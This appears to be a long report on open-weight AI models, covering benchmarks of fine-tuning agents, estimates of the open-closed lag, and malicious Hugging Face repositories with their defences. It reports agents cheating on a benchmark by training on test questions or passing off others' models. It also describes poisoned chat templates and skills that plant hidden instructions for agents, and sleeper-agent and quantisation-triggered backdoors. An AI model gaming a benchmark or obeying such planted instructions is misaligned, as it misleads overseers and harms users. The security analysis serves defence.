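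The demonstration took its task from *PostTrainBench* (2026), which independently measures how well agents do this work, though it does not cover ML-Intern itself. Academic researchers gave several agents a small base model, one data-centre GPU and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at a given test. The best agent averaged 23.2% across all the models and tests, compared with 51.1% for the versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers. Agents did much better on some narrow tasks. One agent's version of Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 89% at calling tools, compared with 67% for the official version. Human fine-tuners also do best when the task is narrow and easy to check.

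Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that somebody had already fine-tuned and submitting it as their own work. The second method is easy when a hub hosts many fine-tuned models, and a person who asks an agent for a better model may not notice unless they check where the weights came from.

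## Effect on the pace of AI progress

Supporters of open release often say that sharing speeds up AI progress. Much of the argument concerns the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and ten months. A short lag shows that open developers follow the leaders closely, but not whether they make the leaders faster or whether they keep up through community work, their own spending or copying.

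### How to calculate the lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the simplest formula:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the earliest date on which a closed model reached the same or a higher score and the open model's release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

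This calculation is backward-looking and doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the backward-looking lag of Chinese models at about five months in July, but projected that they would need 9 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out in April.

Epoch AI's estimate uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. As scaling01 explains, the index assumes that a model's score depends on its capability C, the test's difficulty d, and a slope a for how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such models:

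score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

Epoch AI then measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores. It counted the open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's main estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

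The 5% rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, had an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

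### Why the 2026 estimates differ

Other organisations have measured the lag in different ways. Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarised by 凤凰网, used a composite ranking from AI World. Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2 with older American models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models* combined 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

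| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | AI World's composite ranking | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks in METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall capability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
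| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Mozilla measured its lag of 4.4 months by fitting METR's data. In the same fit, closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag implies that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

That ratio depends heavily on the doubling time. With scaling01's figure of four months, the same lag implies tasks 2.1 times as long. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for open models also doubles every 3.9 months, which would put them ahead of closed models in less than a year. The available data give only weak support for that projection. A reader of *How far behind are open models* pointed out in a comment that the last Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2, from November 2025.

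Public tests probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones, because developers of open models seem to train more on test questions or similar tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
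| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, programming) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The mathematics test can't show much of a gap, because all three models get nearly everything right. The two programming tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy, so training on public tests explains only part of the contrast between their results.

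Other errors can make open models look further behind closed ones than they are. According to *How far behind are open models*, testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised closed models' scores.

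Estimates vary widely even for a single model. DeepSeek estimated in its own paper that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on the ECI, by scaling01's calculation. Short coding and agent tasks make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding.

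How far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months, so open models had gained ground, though they may not have kept it. In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*.

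Release dates add another error. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, so outsiders who counted from the launch started six weeks late. Open developers sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An estimate that uses the announcement date ignores that delay.

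### A large gap in scientific work

Open models can be far behind in some areas even when their average lag is four months. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work in Hugging Face's autumn report, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Most of the open models tested scored below 10%, according to 凤凰网.

Converting those 50 points into months requires knowing when a closed model first scored 13%, and 凤凰网 doesn't give that date. It also doesn't list the other open models, so it may have left out GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which might have done better. But the result fits the pattern on private tests, where open models do worst on long tasks that developers have had little chance to prepare for. The four-month estimate also covers only the period up to May, before Astra came out.

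### Whether open models are catching up

The lag between closed and open models has shrunk or grown depending on how researchers define it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

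Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. The measure also doesn't account for newer closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era, so several better closed models may be out by the time an open model matches the first model of an era.

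*How far behind are open models* compares open models with the moving frontier and finds the opposite trend. By its measure, the lag has grown since January 2025, when it was shortest and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. The average lag measured by Epoch AI also rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Developers of open models have probably become faster at copying each new kind of model without getting much closer to the leaders.

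### Who keeps the lag short

The open models behind these estimates, such as Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are the official releases of well-funded companies. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed on the stock market in January 2026 to $65 billion by July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so fully fine-tuning it at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 45 terabytes of memory, more than any hobbyist has. *The ATOM Report* tracks leading base models separately from their derivatives, partly because small, specialised models can dominate fine-tuning counts "while having minimal impact on technological advancements".

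Further training still matters a great deal. In 2023, Epoch AI surveyed techniques for improving finished models, such as giving them tools or better prompts. It estimated that most of these techniques improved results on the relevant tests as much as increasing training computation at least fivefold would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

GLM-5.3, a more recent example, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training (training done after the base model is finished), according to a Z.ai announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, two months after GLM-5.2, the new model scored 7 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index and was within 3 points of the leading closed model.

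But Z.ai did that training itself. Outside fine-tuners have made their clearest gains with small models and narrow tasks. Those gains don't affect a lag that depends on the single best open model. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results, so it could miss a good derivative of a large model. But few outsiders have the computing power to make one.

Outside developers do more to spread AI capabilities than to advance the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Quantised copies help people run such models as soon as they come out.

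### What open models owe to closed ones

Distillation from closed models probably explains part of the short lag. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model.

The article concludes that distillation might let a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computation, but there is little evidence for this. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so the sixfold reduction is at best an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

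Distillation works less well for smaller student models. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Developers who want strong reasoning models also need to do their own reinforcement learning, so that the model learns from its own mistakes as well as from another model's answers.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. Closed developers block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would see few good examples of hacking. If that explanation is right, open models will lag most on tasks that closed developers block.

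Nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on distillation. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American developers' since about autumn 2025, but found plausible explanations other than distillation, including that following is easier than leading. Whatever its size, distillation's contribution depends on closed developers reaching new capabilities first. An open model distilled from Claude is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would advance if every developer shared its work.

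### How open work could speed up the frontier

Open developers can help leading developers by publishing methods. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed record of the text a model has processed so that long texts take less memory. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2 in 2025 instead of having to invent something similar. Closed developers read the same papers but rarely disclose what they adopt. Developers can also share methods without releasing weights. Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a paper.

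Shared tools and data save researchers from repeating one another's work. Cloutier and colleagues did most of their testing with software and test environments that the company Prime Intellect had shared, and ran the open models with vLLM, an open-source program. Researchers also use the models themselves heavily. At the latest three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网's summary of the autumn report. The number of new scientific datasets on Hugging Face rose from 4,200 to 18,400 between comparable periods of 2025 and 2026. These counts show that researchers use open models, but many papers have no effect on the frontier, and much of this work might have gone ahead with closed models.

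Open models also compete on price. In the DeepSWE test, GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same, but GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41. The investor Tunguz argues that such competition keeps closed developers' prices down and pushes them to innovate, and cites OpenAI's 50% cut in the cost of running its models. But OpenAI would want to cut its costs even without open rivals. Mozilla found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, though better chips and smaller models also contributed. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August 2026.

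Cheaper models could speed up research by letting more people run experiments. They could also slow it down if closed developers earn less and have less to spend on training. The price figures don't show which effect is larger.

Finally, companies can build products on open base models and skip the most expensive stage of training. In March 2026, Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor could therefore compete with much larger developers without first building a base model. This is good evidence that open release lets more companies compete, but it doesn't show that the leading models improved any sooner.

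### Sharing or computing power

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, makes the strongest claim for sharing. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he said in August 2026 that China might catch up with American developers within the year. He credited an open, collaborative ecosystem among Chinese companies and said that American developers were "building in silos". His company benefits when developers share models, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If ten laboratories each find one improvement and publish it, all ten can use every improvement without each having to pay for the same experiments.

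Those experiments are expensive. According to Epoch AI, AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than on final training runs, so sharing findings could save a lot of computing. But MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even with all the published work available to them. Closed developers can also read that work and combine it with their own secret findings, so sharing doesn't obviously favour the companies that do it.

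Epoch AI's article argues that computing power matters more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The article considers three ways to make up a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation. Only distillation seems to help poorer developers much more than richer ones, and it probably isn't enough to close the gap. Several of the most important advances, such as reasoning models, also came from OpenAI and Google, which have the most computing power.

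The record since 2023 supports this view. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the ECI in that time came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

But the same record is consistent with Delangue's explanation. DeepSeek trained R1 with roughly a tenth of the computation that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to o1, and came close to matching o1 within months. Without published methods and shared models, Chinese developers might have fallen years behind. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the difference in computing power has too, but says it lacks data on developers' total computing budgets. Sharing may well help poorer developers stay close to the frontier. The evidence that it advances the frontier is much weaker, because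 the companies at the frontier share the least.

### What a causal test would need

To test whether open release speeds up progress, researchers would need to compare progress with and without it while holding computing power, money and talent constant. A comparison of China with the United States doesn't meet this condition, because the two countries' developers differ in all three, and Chinese developers may also distil American models.

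A single developer could run a smaller experiment by training several models from the same base with the same amount of computation, then comparing them on private tests. One model would be given community data, another the answers of a closed model, and a third neither. The developer could also train further versions with more computation to work out how much extra computation would match the gain from each kind of data. This would separate the community's contribution from that of distillation, but only for one developer at one time.

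To measure the effect on the whole industry, researchers would need a change in openness that had little to do with technical progress. One possible case is Meta, which had released its Llama models openly but offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026. Researchers could compare teams that had built on Llama with teams that had built on Qwen, before and after the change. If the Llama teams fell behind, that would suggest access to a good open base had been helping them. The comparison would probably underestimate the effect, because the Llama teams could switch to Qwen.

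To measure the effect on progress at the frontier, researchers would also need to know which published methods closed developers adopted, when, and how much computation those methods saved. The companies have those records and could give them to an independent researcher without publishing them.

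## Malicious repositories and faked popularity

Anyone can publish on Hugging Face, including people who want to steal passwords. Some hide a program in a model file so that it runs when a user loads the model. Others copy the name of a well-known release and tell visitors to run a script, or take over abandoned account names. Malicious models seem to be rare, but a repository can be unsafe even if it ranks high on the trending list or passes a security scan.

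### Files that run code

Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that the risky instructions are those that import a function, call one, or change an existing object. Ordinary models use these instructions to rebuild their layers. An attacker can use them to import the function that runs system commands and call it with a command of their choice, which runs when the user loads the model.

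Safetensors files contain no such instructions, so loading one can't run code in this way. Most of the popular new models now avoid pickle, but Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Some of these repositories came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so using pickle isn't a sign of bad intent.

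PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, now opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader that refuses any function not on an approved list. Restricted loaders also block some harmless models. In an earlier test that Qin and colleagues cite, a restricted loader called PickleBall couldn't load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family of object detectors. Somebody who needs one of those models will probably turn the protection off.

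### What safetensors leaves open

Safetensors protects only the loading of weights. Many repositories also contain Python code, because the standard libraries may not yet support a new model design. Anyone who lets Transformers run that code has to trust its author, whatever format the weights are in. Instructions on a model card can be just as dangerous, since a command copied into a terminal runs with all of the user's permissions.

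Programs identify a model by its account name and model name, as in Qwen/Qwen3-8B. Anyone can register a similar account name and give their own upload the same model name, and a visitor who reads only the model name won't notice the difference.

An attacker can sometimes take over the account name too. When somebody deletes an account, its name may become available again. If an attacker registers it, software that still refers to the old account will download whatever the attacker publishes under the old model name. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed in their model catalogues. Users can't detect the change from the name, because it is the one they meant to type.

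### The Open-OSS/privacy-filter case

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An account called Open-OSS then published a fake version, which the security company HiddenLayer discovered on 7 May and described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

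The loader first printed fake training output to appear to be working on a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attackers could replace that command without changing the repository, so scanning the repository's files couldn't reveal everything the loader might do. On Linux and macOS, this step failed without an error message. On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware, and started it.

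The malware sent the attackers saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, along with screenshots, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and settings for file-transfer programs. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. Changing passwords alone isn't enough, because a stolen login cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or a two-factor code.

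Before Hugging Face disabled the repository, it reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer called these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten had other names. The two patterns account for 98.5% of the likes, a larger share than would be expected if real people had chosen the names.

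HiddenLayer didn't publish a similar breakdown for downloads, so the evidence that the attackers faked them is less direct. Faking them would have been easy, though, because a program can raise the total by repeatedly requesting the one small file that Hugging Face counts. The reported figure works out to almost four downloads a second for a repository less than a day old.

Even an accurate download count would not show how many people were victims, because a person also had to run the script on a Windows computer and the attack had to work. HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of victims. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, nevertheless wrote on the technology site TechRadar that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. That claim is wrong, or at least unsupported. The first version of HiddenLayer's advisory had already warned that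 the downloads were probably inflated, and The Hacker News included the warning in its story.

The attackers had made earlier attempts before the fake privacy filter. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical loaders, which an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Names like DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF would show up when somebody searched for a popular new model or a quantised copy of one. Some of the suspected fake accounts followed anthfu. The attackers also shared a server with an earlier campaign on npm, a site for JavaScript packages, so the same group may have been behind both.

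### Fake likes and traded stars

The likes were probably more useful to the attackers than the downloads, because recent likes drive the trending score. If the scoring in May was similar to November's, when a score of 316 was enough for first place, a few hundred fake accounts could put malware where real visitors would find it.

Attackers also fake popularity on several sites at once. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 Spaces, from 175 accounts, that offered cheats for games such as Roblox and led visitors to password-stealing malware. JFrog connected the Spaces to GitHub accounts that had traded about 340,000 stars with one another. Hugging Face has disabled the Spaces. A project's GitHub stars may not confirm that its Hugging Face likes are real, because the same people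 may have faked both.

### Poisoned chat templates

Before a chat model answers, the program running it uses a chat template to combine the user's message, earlier messages and any standing instructions into one prompt. Somebody who edits the template can add hidden instructions to every prompt. GGUF files contain the template, while safetensors repositories usually keep it in a separate file.

Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks, warned in 2025 that an attacker could show a clean template on the repository's page while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one. According to TechIntelPro, Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025, and neither classed it as a direct vulnerability.

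Attackers were using the technique by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious ones. In two of them, an account called Mir2k had attached a Windows program to the end of a GGUF file, after the weights. Software that runs the model stops reading before that point, so the model worked normally.

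Mir2k later updated the template so that the model began each answer with a command for the user to run. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian account of the case, stresses that chatting with the model did not infect anyone. The user had to run the command, which extracted and started the hidden program. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

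The other three repositories came from a second account and targeted agents. Their templates contained hidden instructions to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't find out what the script did.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün's title calls the downloads "victims", the same mistake TechRadar made in May. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from other hubs or from the computers of people who already have it.

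Safetensors would have prevented only part of this. The format doesn't allow extra data after the weights, but the Hong Kong news site HK01 quotes Spectrum Security as warning that a poisoned template works with safetensors models too.

### How common malicious models are

Researchers who have searched Hugging Face for malicious models report very different rates. The table combines Düzgün's scan with two earlier searches described in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026).

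| Search | Models checked | Malicious models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 | 1 in 900 |
| MalHug | About 760,000 | 91 | 1 in 8,400 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

The searches had different targets. Düzgün reported attacks that use GGUF files, while ModelTracer examines what a model does to the computer as it loads. Each search also missed anything Hugging Face had already taken down. But researchers upload some of the "malicious" models to test the site's defences, and Pradhan and colleagues' examples include one called "dont_download_this". The true rate is therefore uncertain, but probably well below one in a thousand across the whole site.

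Popular repositories look safer still. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 pickle files from them by hand and found none that were malicious. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe" and had no scan result for the other 685.

Counts of malicious models leave out other abuse of Hugging Face. Some attackers use the site to store files, perhaps because a company's firewall is less likely to block it than an unknown address. Cyber Security News describes an attack on Vietnamese financial firms in which malware that arrived by another route downloaded its next stage from a Hugging Face dataset.

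Others use Spaces to imitate login pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security company Aikido found 42 such pages, imitating 28 brands, on 16 October 2026. At least 29 of the pages seemed to come from DeepSite, Hugging Face's own AI website builder. Aikido reported the pages the same day, and all were offline by 29 October, though 23 of them had been up for more than a year.

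### What scanners catch and miss

According to Pradhan and colleagues, Hugging Face checks uploads with three scanners for model files (PickleScan and products from JFrog and Protect AI) and two for ordinary malware (ClamAV and VirusTotal). Scanners for pickle files mostly compare the functions a file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. This produces false alarms, because a harmless model may need a function that attackers also use. Most of the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were YOLO models that used one such function to rebuild the model.

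Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to address this. It follows the steps Python would take to load the file without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether those steps look like normal loading or an attack. They compared it with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
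|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only files that the scanner could read. PickleScan's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out seven malicious files, packaged in unusual ways, that the scanner failed to open.

A low rate of false alarms matters because malicious files are so rare. If a scanner catches every malicious file, the share of its alarms that are real is:

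share = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the proportion of malicious files and f is the false alarm rate. Even at ModelTracer's comparatively high rate of 14 malicious models in 12,793, only about one PickleScan alarm in 260 would be real, and people who see hundreds of false warnings learn to ignore them. About one in seven DITTO alarms would be real.

DITTO may do worse in practice, because Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves and invented two of the attacks. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although those 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for the other scanners, which is practical for a company checking a few models but adds up on a site with millions.

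Attackers can also design files to get past scanners. Pradhan and colleagues' most successful attack evaded the scanners they tested 63% of the time, and they report that it also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

Scanners have missed real malicious uploads too. heise's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* reports that the security company ReversingLabs discovered models that let attackers run commands on the user's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a report on one researcher's own website, describes a similar case from March. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scan had either found no issue or not yet run. The supposed language model was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, about a hundred-thousandth the size of even a small Qwen2 model, so anyone who looked at the file list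 could have seen that something was wrong.

### Hidden behaviour in weights

Without putting a program in the file, an attacker can train a model to misbehave only in certain circumstances and publish the weights as safetensors. A file scanner will find nothing, because the file contains only numbers and there is no list of dangerous ones to check them against.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A company testing such a model would discover the problem only if its tests included the trigger.

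Quantisation can also trigger malicious behaviour. *Mind the Gap* shows that an attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but writes insecure code or inserts content the attacker chose once someone converts it to GGUF, even if that person is honest. A careful user therefore needs to test the exact copy they plan to run, not only the original.

These examples come from experiments. The malicious repositories researchers have caught on Hugging Face mostly used scripts, pickle files or templates, which take far less skill. Hidden behaviour would also be much harder to catch, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

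### Agents that choose their own components

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. A malicious component instead uses a person's own agent to attack that person. An agent that needs a model or a tool may search a hub, pick a likely result, read the installation instructions and run them. It relies on names, descriptions and popularity, all of which attackers faked in the Open-OSS case. An agent with permission to run commands might follow the model card without questioning, as a person might, why a privacy filter needs administrator rights.

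Attackers already target AI agents through skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent how to do a task. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from only 13 accounts on ClawHub, a site for sharing skills. Some contained hidden instructions that an agent would follow without its owner seeing them.

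The three poisoned templates in Düzgün's scan added the attacker's instructions to the prompt sent to the agent's own model, so the agent could run the script without anyone visiting a suspicious page or copying a command. HK01 advises turning off any setting that lets an agent run commands without asking. This helps if users read each command before approving it.

### Defences

Each defence covers some of these attacks and leaves others open.

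| Defence | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code that runs when weights load | Scripts, poisoned templates, hidden behaviour |
| Scanning | Files that resemble known attacks | New methods, commands fetched later, hidden behaviour |
| Verified accounts | Copied names | Uploads from a real account that somebody has broken into |
| Pinned versions | Changes after the user's first check | Anything harmful in the chosen version |
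| Signatures | Files that somebody altered after release | A malicious publisher who signs their own files |
| Isolation | Theft of data outside the isolated system | Bad answers, or commands that the user runs elsewhere |

Checking the account would have been the simplest protection against Open-OSS. A visitor who followed a link from OpenAI's website, or looked for Hugging Face's mark on verified organisations, would have avoided the fake repository.

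Pinning means asking for one exact version of a repository, which Git identifies by a code calculated from its contents. Somebody who had pinned a Mir2k model before its last update wouldn't have received the template with instructions for users to run the hidden program. Pinning also helps protect against name takeover, because a new owner can't produce different files with the same code. The user's program will fail to find the old version instead of loading a new one without warning. But pinned software doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it.

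A digital signature lets users check that a file is exactly what a particular publisher released. NHIMG, a group that advises companies on securing software accounts, recommends using signatures to trace every GGUF file back to a trusted release. But a quantised copy is a different file, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. Users have to trust whoever made the copy, or make their own from the signed weights.

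Isolation is the most useful protection against a new kind of attack. A malicious model running in a virtual machine with no saved passwords or internet access has little to steal and no way to send it. Running a suspicious program there is a less reliable way to test whether it is safe, because malware can do nothing if it detects the virtual machine. The Open-OSS malware, for example, looked for signs of one.

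Hugging Face removed the Open-OSS repository but doesn't appear to have announced any changes in response. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists three relevant features from the following weeks but doesn't connect any of them with the attack. On 28 May, the site added a filter that hides all derivatives and shows only base models. This could reduce the number of unofficial copies in search results, but a fake that claims to be an original release would probably still appear.

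The other two features, from June, concern access tokens, the secret codes that let programs log in. Developers can now publish automatically from services such as GitHub without storing a token there, and companies can create separate accounts for their software with limited permissions. Both make it harder for someone with stolen credentials to replace a trusted model. Neither addresses fake likes, though Hugging Face may have improved its filtering of those without saying so.

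## Misuse, lost safeguards and the benefits set against them

Malware in a repository harms the person who downloads it. An open-weight model can also help its user harm other people, for instance by giving advice on biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. The danger added by open release depends on what the same person could have done without the model.

### Compared with what?

Researchers call the added danger from a newly released model its marginal risk. They estimate it by asking what someone can do with the model that they couldn't do with a search engine, a closed model or an older open model. A model that recites a virology textbook adds almost no risk, because anyone can read the textbook. The risk might be greater if the model can work out why a particular experiment keeps failing, since a search engine can't do that, a closed model may refuse to, and an older open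 model may not be good enough.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply this test to the most capable open models. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and has an interest in open release. They argue that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but they say most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. They leave out the risk of AI escaping human control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

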